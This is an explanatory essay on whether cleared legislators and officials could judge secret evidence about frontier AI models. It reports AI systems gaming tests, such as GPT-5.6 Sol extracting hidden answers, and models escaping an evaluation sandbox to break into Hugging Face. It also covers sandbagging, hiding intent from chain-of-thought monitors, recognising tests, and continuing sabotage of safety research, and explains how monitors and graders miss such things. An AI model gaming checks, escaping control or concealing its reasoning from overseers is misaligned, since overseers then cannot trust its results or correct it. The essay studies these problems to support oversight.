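# Technical expertise among cleared overseers of frontier AI models

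## What is a cleared overseer, and why might AI models need one?

A security clearance is a government's judgement that a person will keep its secrets. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and an agency grants one after looking into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record. The standard background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. A cleared overseer is someone whose job is to check a secret programme from outside it, and who either holds a clearance or gets the same access through their office, as members of Congress do. The best-known examples sit on the congressional committees that oversee the intelligence agencies.

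Several writers on AI policy now expect that the most capable AI models will need similar checking, because their developers may build and use them out of public view. Whether a cleared overseer could do this depends partly on what the developer or the government shares, and partly on whether the overseer can understand it.

### What a clearance permits and forbids

A clearance alone gives its holder access to very little, because the holder also needs a "need to know". Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed US classification since 2009, someone in the executive branch must determine that the person needs the specific information for an official task. The most sensitive material is further restricted to compartments, which are open only to named people who have each signed a separate agreement. Two officials with identical Top Secret clearances may therefore be barred from discussing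 their work with each other.

Compartmenting a programme is a nuisance for the people inside it, but it means that a spy who recruits one of them learns only part of the programme. It also removes most of the ways an overseer would normally check a claim that is too technical to judge alone. A legislator who doubts a briefing on drug safety can phone a pharmacologist, or state the doubt in public and see who answers. If the briefing is on a compartmented programme, the legislator cannot even ask a colleague unless the colleague has also been admitted. An outside expert needs a clearance and then admission to the compartment. The agency that runs the programme usually controls admission, so it has a say in who may help its overseer.

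Overseers would find it even harder to make their doubts public. Most people with clearances would risk prosecution if they did. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but both chambers forbid members to disclose classified material and can punish those who do.

Mistakes in open science get corrected mainly because other people notice them. Few other people can do that inside a compartment, so catching mistakes there depends more on the overseer's own knowledge.

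### How developers train and test a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a very large network of numbers called weights, which determine what text the model produces from the text it receives. The developer starts with random weights and has the network guess the next word across roughly an internet's worth of text. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right words more likely.

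The result can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer therefore trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts, often guided by a written description of how the model should behave. In another stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts huge numbers of tasks, such as programming problems. A grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, which may not be what the developer intended. If an answer that merely looks honest scores as well as an honest one, training does not favor the honest one.

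*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how AI development might go by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, explains that a company can train a model on written goals and prohibitions but cannot look inside it to confirm that they took hold. An investigator can ask the programmers of ordinary software what each part of the code does, but a trained model has no such code to explain. The company has to watch how the model behaves in the situations it can set up, and form a theory. Researchers' methods for examining the network's internal activity have improved, but Semafor still wrote in 2026 that nobody knows exactly how large language models work or whether people can completely control them.

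So testing mostly means trying the model on particular cases. Testers set tasks with known answers and count the successes. They ask for help with weapons or computer break-ins to see whether the model refuses, and how much it can do when it complies. They also stage situations in which misbehaviour would bring an advantage and nobody appears to be watching. Each result holds for the cases they tried, and extending it to all the others takes judgement. An overseer would have to check that judgement more than the scores.

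### Why a model used only inside its developer escapes notice

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Developers commonly use frontier models internally for some time before releasing them. Stix and colleagues expect this period to grow, and expect some models never to be released. They argue that a model that can do the work of AI researchers helps its owner build the next model, and that the leading company gains most from this, so it has a commercial reason to keep its best system to itself.

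Releasing a model exposes it to many people with no stake in its reputation, including paying customers, journalists, academics, and hobbyists who try to break it. The company often fixes the problems they find. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats this public scrutiny as one of the main things that keep developers accountable, and points out that internal use produces no comparable signals. Most legal duties also begin only when a company releases a system to others. Yet the internal version may be riskier. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that internal systems run with fewer safeguards than the versions customers get, and they are especially worried about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors.

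In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a letter from a group of senators to the White House published by Senator Warner's office (2026). OpenAI had no upcoming release planned for any of the models involved, according to a disclosure quoted by Fortune (2026). Outsiders learned of the attack because it had a victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's incident report dates the finding that its agents were probably responsible to July 20. If the models had done something equally alarming that stayed on OpenAI's machines, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI to notice and to tell them.

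None of this requires clearances yet. A model in internal use is normally a trade secret, and the company can show it to anyone it likes under a non-disclosure agreement. Clearances become necessary when the government classifies the work, and some people want it to classify much of it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all mental work). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers such a project and warns that it could amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else, because it would monopolise the computing power. The government has already taken a smaller step towards secrecy. In August 2026 the White House decided to share its framework for vetting frontier models only with participating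 companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, argued in its *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* that the government has equally critical interests in protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies and in monitoring what they build, and that it can pursue both together. Cleared overseers are the obvious way to try, since they can examine the companies' work without publishing what they see.

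### Being shown the evidence and understanding it

Overseers need access to material such as documents, test results, logs and perhaps the model itself, and they need to be able to understand it. Disputes about secret oversight tend to be about access, since overseers can't judge what they can't see. But an overseer with complete access may still learn almost nothing if they can't interpret the material.

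Some developers publish all of a model's weights for anyone to download. A legislator who downloads them literally has full access to the model. But the weights are billions of numbers, and neither the legislator nor an expert could determine by reading them whether the model would help someone attack a power grid. The expert would, however, know which tests to run and how far to trust the results.

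Overseers who understand less also tend to get less access to information. An overseer who does not know that a test exists will not ask for its results, so a briefer (an employee of the overseen body who explains its work) can answer every question truthfully and still leave out what mattered.

### Who has proposed cleared oversight of AI

In one of the more detailed plans, Stix and colleagues propose that each company create an internal team to test a model before staff may use it, and a separate board to read the team's report and decide whether internal use can go ahead. The board could also call for regular updates, audit who has access, and monitor usage through dashboards and logs. Its members could be independent outside experts appointed by the company, or they could come from selected government agencies. Stix and colleagues think the second option is more likely to be needed as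 models begin to matter for national security. That version is close to a body of cleared overseers, though they discuss clearances mainly as a condition for the company's own staff, whose access they would limit on a need-to-know basis.

Stix and colleagues include expertise in their description of the independent board but name no skills for the board of officials, a difference they do not dwell on. They do allow an unsure board to consult outside experts, and elsewhere they mention specialised teams within agencies that could review information and veto decisions. They set much stricter requirements for the people who run the tests, who should be qualified experts with access to the model's intermediate reasoning, the ability to train it further, and adequate time. So under the government version, officials without technical expertise might decide what the experts' tests mean. Perhaps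 they assumed the officials would be competent, but that is not a safe assumption, because CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, found technical expertise in advanced AI concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up.

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an oversight body faces this difficulty. A company called OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house, and only a small circle, including a few dozen US officials, knows what they can do. The government demands clearances for everyone who works on the models. After a leak reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers, the White House and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. Worried researchers brief the committee, and less worried colleagues and executives argue the opposite.

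*AI 2027* has two endings, which split at the committee's vote. After the same briefings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Members vote to slow down because of public pressure and their own fears, not because they understand the technical evidence any better. The company vets and brings in several dozen outside specialists only after that vote. They multiply its expertise on the problem by five, and they catch copies of the model in contradictory lies by asking persistent follow-up questions. In the ending where work continues, people can still read all of the monitoring system's code but can no longer understand it, and the committee receives only the evidence that will reassure it.

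The scenario is fiction, so it cannot show how a real committee would behave, and the group that wrote it says it does not endorse many of the choices in either ending. But Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the group ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing the scenario, so it is at least an informed guess. It also depicts a weakness that most discussion of oversight neglects, which is that a committee can be briefed and still be unable to settle anything because its members cannot evaluate what they are told.

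Other proposals address governments that build or use AI themselves. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for robust oversight of any national project, arguing that traditional checks and balances were not designed for such a concentration of power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to police how governments use AI. The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to require its own approval before the executive branch deploys certain systems, because legislators cannot foresee every design choice and write rules for it in advance. This argument is sound as far as it goes, but members would need to understand more, because they would be voting on the design choices themselves, presumably with very little outside help when the system is classified.

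The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to the classified benchmarking of models under Executive Order 14409 on the grounds that nobody involved is equipped to catch technical errors. It wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit laboratories with long-term government sponsorship, as third-party assessors of the evaluation standards. Officials would then not need to become experts themselves, provided they could rely on the laboratories.

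The other initiative comes from a developer. In August, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it would help oversight bodies acquire the expertise and tools to oversee government use of AI. By making the offer, OpenAI acknowledges that these bodies need help. But some overseers could then learn what good evidence looks like from a company whose models they may later have to judge.

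### Legislators, staff and rotating officials

In the United States, the overseers would mostly be legislators, their cleared staff, and officials who hold their posts for only a few years. They are not usually chosen for deep knowledge of machine learning.

Legislators have the most power, since they can cut a budget, call a hearing or change the law. They also have the least time, because an intelligence committee is only one of their assignments. Voters rarely elect them for their ability to read test results. Cleared staff do much of the reading and can build up knowledge over many years, but they can use it only where they are admitted. Some briefings exclude them, including those for the Gang of Eight, a small group of congressional leaders.

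Rotating officials include political appointees, military officers and civil servants on loan from other agencies. They may work closer to a programme than anyone in Congress does, and some arrive with technical training, but their posts are temporary. Someone who takes a year to learn what a developer's tests can and cannot show may have only another year or two to use that knowledge, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the models and the tests.

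## What would an overseer have to be able to judge?

A new overseer would have to learn quickly how to judge what a model can do, how its developer trained it, and whether the evidence for its safety is sound. Developers and outside testers published a lot about all three in 2026. A briefer in a secret programme would probably bring similar material.

### One model, three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is best known for measuring their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and records how consistently it finishes each one. METR then fits a curve to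 the results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put code that exposed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

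The result depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A legislator who heard only the 11.3-hour figure would conclude that little had changed, since it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. If the briefer said 270 hours, which Transformer translates into nearly seven working weeks, the same legislator might think the model could take over whole projects. Both figures are real METR estimates. The legislator could expose the problem by asking what was done with the runs in which the model broke the rules.

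Someone who knows the method would also ask how many long tasks the estimate is based on. The longest tasks take people about a day, so the 270-hour figure comes from extending the curve far past the data. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't help much, because it leaves METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

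The right way to score cheating depends on what the overseer wants to know. Counting it as failure makes sense if the overseer is asking whether the model can be trusted with a software project. But if the overseer is worried that the model could break out of a restricted computer system, finding and exploiting bugs is close to the skill in question, and a score that counts it as failure could be badly misleading.

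METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. The finding a government would care about most therefore rested partly on the developer's own numbers, and an overseer should ask to see those numbers too. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

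### How the software around a model changes its score

A harness is the software that gives a model tools and memory during a test. Its effect can be very large, as shown by the results of a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models, is made up of unfamiliar turn-based games. People can solve all of the games, which come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

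ARC Prize ran Astra on its benchmark in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even with its reasoning setting off, it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best score in the Standard harness.

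The press widely reported a score of 99.9%, next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. A lay reader would conclude from the two scores that OpenAI had gone from near-total failure to near-perfection in one step. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

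The older model's low score was partly due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six in OpenAI's own harness.

An overseer should therefore ask whether both models ran in the same harness, and which harness the developer's staff use in their own work. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and the Provider Adapter as a test of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter is probably more relevant to a model in internal deployment, since the developer will use the best software it has.

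Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard. An overseer needs little expertise to ask which harness the testers used, but judging whether they did enough requires knowing what else they could have tried, such as more computing time, better tools, different instructions, or further training on similar tasks. The scores can also be odd. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and only 17.5% with a low amount of reasoning. A specialist would want to know why before drawing conclusions from the other settings, but most other people would probably not notice the drop.

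### When the test itself is broken

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark built from real software projects. The model has to write a new feature, and automated tests determine whether it succeeded. On the 731 public tasks, frontier models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a coding benchmark that began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. The first process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

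An overseer can't simply correct the score for the broken tasks, because some faults lower it and others raise it. Some tests require details that are missing from the instructions, so correct solutions fail. Some instructions leave out requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

Even so, anyone who can subtract could notice something odd in these numbers. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would score 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may explain this, or the model may have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' recorded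 histories. A careful legislator could notice the discrepancy, but somebody has to read the records of the model's runs to find the cause.

Specialists trusted this test until recently. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark that it had found to be flawed, and then had to retract the recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks that were too easy to pass, so the two figures may not conflict as much as they seem to. An overseer who had learned a year earlier which coding benchmark the experts preferred would now be relying on the wrong one.

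### Did the graders see the model's reasoning?

Frontier models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning is one of the most useful things a monitor can read, because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. In a 2025 OpenAI study, a monitor read the reasoning and actions of a model that had to make a program pass its tests. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to get around the tests.

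Reinforcement learning can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence of misbehaviour. If the automatic grader sees the chain of thought as well as the final work, and gives a lower score when the reasoning mentions cheating, training will favour reasoning that doesn't mention it. The model can achieve this by cheating less or by leaving the cheating out of the text. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that training directly on the chain of thought does not remove all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent. If a briefer reports that staff read the model's reasoning and found nothing alarming, the overseer needs to know whether training had taught the model to leave alarming things out.

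Anthropic meant to keep its scoring code from seeing models' chains of thought, but a technical error exposed them and Anthropic largely failed to notice when it happened. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that the error affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, in tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, office work, and some science and engineering. The same error had affected two earlier models. Anthropic was uncertain how much it had changed the final model's reasoning.

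To discover that Anthropic had accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT), an overseer would have had to examine the exact inputs that the graders received. Reading Anthropic's policy would not have revealed the problem, because the policy was fine. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 random samples of those inputs would probably have caught the problem, provided the reader knew to look for exposed reasoning. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that 100 independent ones all look clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000.

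Sampling works less well for rare errors. Another mistake, in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so a random set of 100 samples would have had less than a 1% chance of including an affected one. For such cases, Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought and having a program check whether the grader's score changes. It guesses that noticing the larger error should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch such errors before training might have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

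Some of the checking therefore requires little technical expertise. A cleared lawyer could confirm that someone independent had drawn the sample, and with some coaching could probably learn to recognise a chain of thought in it. The lawyer would be less likely to think of asking for the sample. Checking the code of every training environment, or running the program that alters the reasoning, is a job for a machine-learning engineer.

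An overseer would need records such as training transcripts and model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), and some of these may not survive unless the developer plans to keep them. In September 2026 OpenAI published training guidelines under which automatic graders should not see the chain of thought, and developers should store transcripts in a form nobody can later alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November the company agreed to show outside assessors model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

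### Deciding whether the mistake did any harm

The effect of an exposure on the model is much harder to judge. OpenAI found that it had made a similar mistake with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. After investigating, it concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much damage. Its main evidence was that showing the graders the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and that a measure of how well monitors could use the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

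Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (reinforcement learning) mostly agrees. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry he would have had about deploying the models, because it rules out a large and obvious effect. A small effect remains possible. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts, the model might learn over a long training run to stop mentioning such goals, while its other reasoning and the monitoring measure stayed the same.

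Whether such a weak pressure could have mattered depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did in total. OpenAI knows the figure but considers it commercially sensitive. Redwood Research calls it the most important fact missing from the company's account. A cleared overseer might well be allowed to see the figure, but would have to know to ask for it.

The review also multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 0.00015, which is ten times too large. The correct figure weakens the case for worry somewhat, but we can't tell how much without OpenAI's secret number. Any reader of a public post can catch such a mistake with a calculator, but it might go uncorrected in a review restricted to a compartment.

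The reviewer then considers three attitudes to missing information. If he assumes that the gaps would turn out in OpenAI's favour, its conclusion looks very reasonable. If he ignores claims made without evidence, it looks a bit worse. If he assumes that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade him, the case is not convincing at all. Overseers would have to choose among these attitudes, and technical knowledge alone doesn't settle the choice. The specialist's questions did improve the evidence, because OpenAI added answers to the most important ones before publishing.

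### Following one safety claim through its steps

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a full safety case for an AI system could easily run to hundreds of pages, but should still be a clear argument that others can check. Developers are some way from this. In its September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", citing the difficulty of making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the new processes the company had introduced.

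The *Alignment Risk Update*, a good document to practise on, assesses whether Mythos Preview might act on its own in ways that contribute to serious harm later, for example by tampering with safety research inside Anthropic. Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It reasons that the model would have to attempt something harmful and succeed, and argues that the model is unlikely to try and that monitoring and security would probably stop it if it did.

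The first half begins with experience of earlier models, which showed no sign of hidden, consistent bad goals over long use. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, but the model was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases, so Anthropic gives this point less weight than before.

The next step in the argument is that serious misalignment would probably have left signs in the training data, where monitors would have seen them. Anthropic's monitors caught most of the known kinds of misbehaviour it tested them on, but did considerably worse when the misbehaviour had been repeatedly disguised. The result may not hold for kinds that Anthropic did not try.

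Anthropic also ran behavioural tests on the model, which are reassuring only if the model could not have been hiding something. So Anthropic measured how well the model could carry out a secret side task without being detected. On one such test, the success rate with long chains of thought rose from about 0% in previous models to about 3.8%, which is still low. But Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this task to see how well it could do, and says the model can probably tell that the task is a test. Anthropic therefore cannot rule out that the model deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging.

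A model can recognise that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. This is called evaluation awareness. In behavioural testing, Anthropic's tools for examining the network's internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without saying so in its written reasoning, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have missed these cases. OpenAI has studied a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it is being graded or watched. It found that metagaming increased during training and warned that this reasoning may not stay visible in the text.

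An overseer should notice that some of the evidence is connected. Anthropic says that the technical error that exposed chains of thought during training could have affected the model's ability to keep secrets, and the behavioural tests depend on that ability being weak. One mistake can thus weaken evidence that the document presents in separate chapters. When a briefer lists five reasons for confidence, it helps to ask whether a single failure could remove several of them.

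The overseer should also look for test results that are worse than the developer's overall assessment suggests. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model to date. But in one test, the model took over a task in which somebody had already begun to sabotage safety research. It continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Both statements can be true because the overall assessment sums up many tests. The overseer could ask a briefer, "On which tests did this model do worse than the last one?"

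Some of the document is blacked out to protect commercial secrets or prevent misuse. A cleared overseer might be allowed to read those passages, but nearly all of the argument is already public.

### When models rate the evidence

Training and testing a frontier model produces far more text than people can read, so developers use other models to read it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's monitoring system, in which reviewer models examine a model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a full transcript to decide whether a person needs to look. A statement such as "we reviewed every transcript" may therefore mean that a model reviewed them.

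This is often the only practical option, and it may be a good one, but the overseer needs to know how the raters were checked. The SWE-bench Pro audit is unusually helpful because OpenAI had engineers judge the same tasks as the agents. The engineers called more tasks broken, and the gap was widest for tests that checked too little, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The agents were missing many cases of the fault that most inflates a model's score. The overseer should ask for a random sample that people have rated independently, and for the direction in which their ratings differed from the original ones.

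Outside specialists can find problems that a developer's own checks missed. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for about three weeks to examine its monitoring. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept agents' actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting safeguards already in use, but the two groups had not verified this.

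An overseer would also have to judge whether a fall in detected misbehaviour means that a model is behaving better or that it is hiding more. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and considered it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR says it could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A lay reader would naturally take the same drop for progress. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't distinguish the two explanations, since that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

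In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes Apollo Research's plan to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage the models to subvert their developer's safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. That is two person-years of specialist work, and it covers only part of what a full safety case would need.

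### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

Overseers can't all become AI researchers, and they may not need to. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do technical work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it, without being able to do it. Collins could not have built a gravitational wave detector, but he spent decades among physicists who search for the waves. In a test published in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and most of the specialists who read the answers could not tell which were his.

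Collins and Evans think people acquire interactional expertise mainly through long conversation with practitioners. They rank knowledge from reading technical papers lower, because papers rarely reveal which results the field takes seriously. Someone who had carefully read the published report on SWE-bench Pro might not have known that model developers were losing confidence in it. This is a problem for secret oversight, because the only practitioners an overseer can talk to may be the ones they are supposed to check.

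Asking most of the useful questions in the examples above takes interactional expertise or less, but answering them usually takes contributory expertise, which is narrower than people tend to assume. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro knew software, but that would not qualify them to judge whether a weak training pressure had changed a model's reasoning. A committee with "an AI expert" on its staff might have the right person for only one or two rows of this table.

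| Claim a briefer might make | What someone must know to check it | Expertise required |
|---|---|---|
| "Its time horizon is about 11 hours." | How the testers scored cheating, and how many long tasks remain in the data | Interactional to question it; contributory to score the runs again |
| "It went from 7.8% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3." | Whether both models ran in the same harness | A well-prepared lay reader |
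| "It cannot do this dangerous task." | What else the testers could have tried to draw the ability out | Contributory, in testing models |
| "It passes 80% of a standard coding test." | How many tasks are faulty, and whether the model copied answers | Interactional to ask; contributory, in software, to audit the tasks |
| "Our graders never see the chain of thought." | What the graders' exact inputs contain | A coached reader for a sample; contributory for the whole system |
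| "The accidental exposure did no harm." | The amount of training, and how quickly weak pressure changes a model's reasoning | Contributory, and specialists are still unsure |
| "Our monitor catches misbehaviour." | Who chose the test cases, and how often people checked the ratings | Interactional to ask; contributory to test the monitor |
| "The overall risk is very low." | Which steps the conclusion rests on, and which could fail together | Interactional to follow the argument; contributory, in several fields, to check it |

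### What specialists cannot settle either

Some questions would stay open even if every overseer were a leading researcher. For example, specialists have no agreed measure of how capable a model is. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry set capability limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI published for its own models, because they come from internal code.

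Specialists are also unsure how much it matters whether graders see the chain of thought. Redwood Research severely criticised Anthropic's errors, but one Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's mainly for other reasons, such as the effect that training on final answers has on the reasoning. In its review of OpenAI's evidence, Redwood Research adds that models may pick up unreliable reasoning habits from the outputs of older models, and warns against focusing too much on the accidental grading. An overseer who knows to ask about graders might therefore still be asking about a less important cause.

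The 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that even developers often cannot predict how models will acquire new abilities or explain why they behave as they do, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The report also describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* explains that this gap comes partly from inflated scores and partly from test environments that differ from actual use.

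The experts also found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder over the previous year, according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. One reason, reported in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, is that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The experts could not say whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems, so a competent and honest briefer would have to tell an overseer who asks that nobody knows.

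## How well did the intelligence committees understand what they were told?

On 17 July 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) briefed four members of Congress on a secret programme. The NSA was eavesdropping, without warrants, on the international calls and emails of people inside the United States whom it suspected of ties to al Qaeda. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. "As you know, I am neither a technician nor an attorney," he wrote (quoted in CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*). He felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it.

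Rockefeller complained in his letter to Cheney that security rules kept him from consulting staff or a lawyer of his own, and said he could not settle his concerns without more information and some independent legal or technical expertise. *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (emptywheel, 2008) reproduces the letter in full. The briefing reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department plan to search huge collections of personal data for terrorists. The next day, the Senate voted unanimously to block that project's funding. Rockefeller put a copy of his letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. According to a passage from James Risen's *State of War* that EFF reproduces, there is no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

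Later disclosures supported Rockefeller's hunch, showing that the programme also collected Americans' phone and internet records in bulk. He had noticed the resemblance without technical training but had no way to find out how far it went.

### Could Rockefeller have done more?

The New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005, and Rockefeller released his letter a few days later. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, replied that a senator has real tools for exerting power over the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." He argued that Rockefeller could have talked to him or to the other members who knew about the programme, objected to Cheney in person, or tried to legislate. Roberts said he remembered no objections from Rockefeller, only statements of support, the most recent two weeks earlier. The American Spectator's *Roberts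 Rakes Rockefeller* reproduces Roberts's full statement.

Roberts is right that Rockefeller had people to talk to. Four members of Congress had been in the room, including Roberts. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, also attended, and she later wrote that she could not discuss the programme with anyone, even her committee colleagues. As emptywheel points out, it is odd that the few leaders who knew did not at least discuss it with each other.

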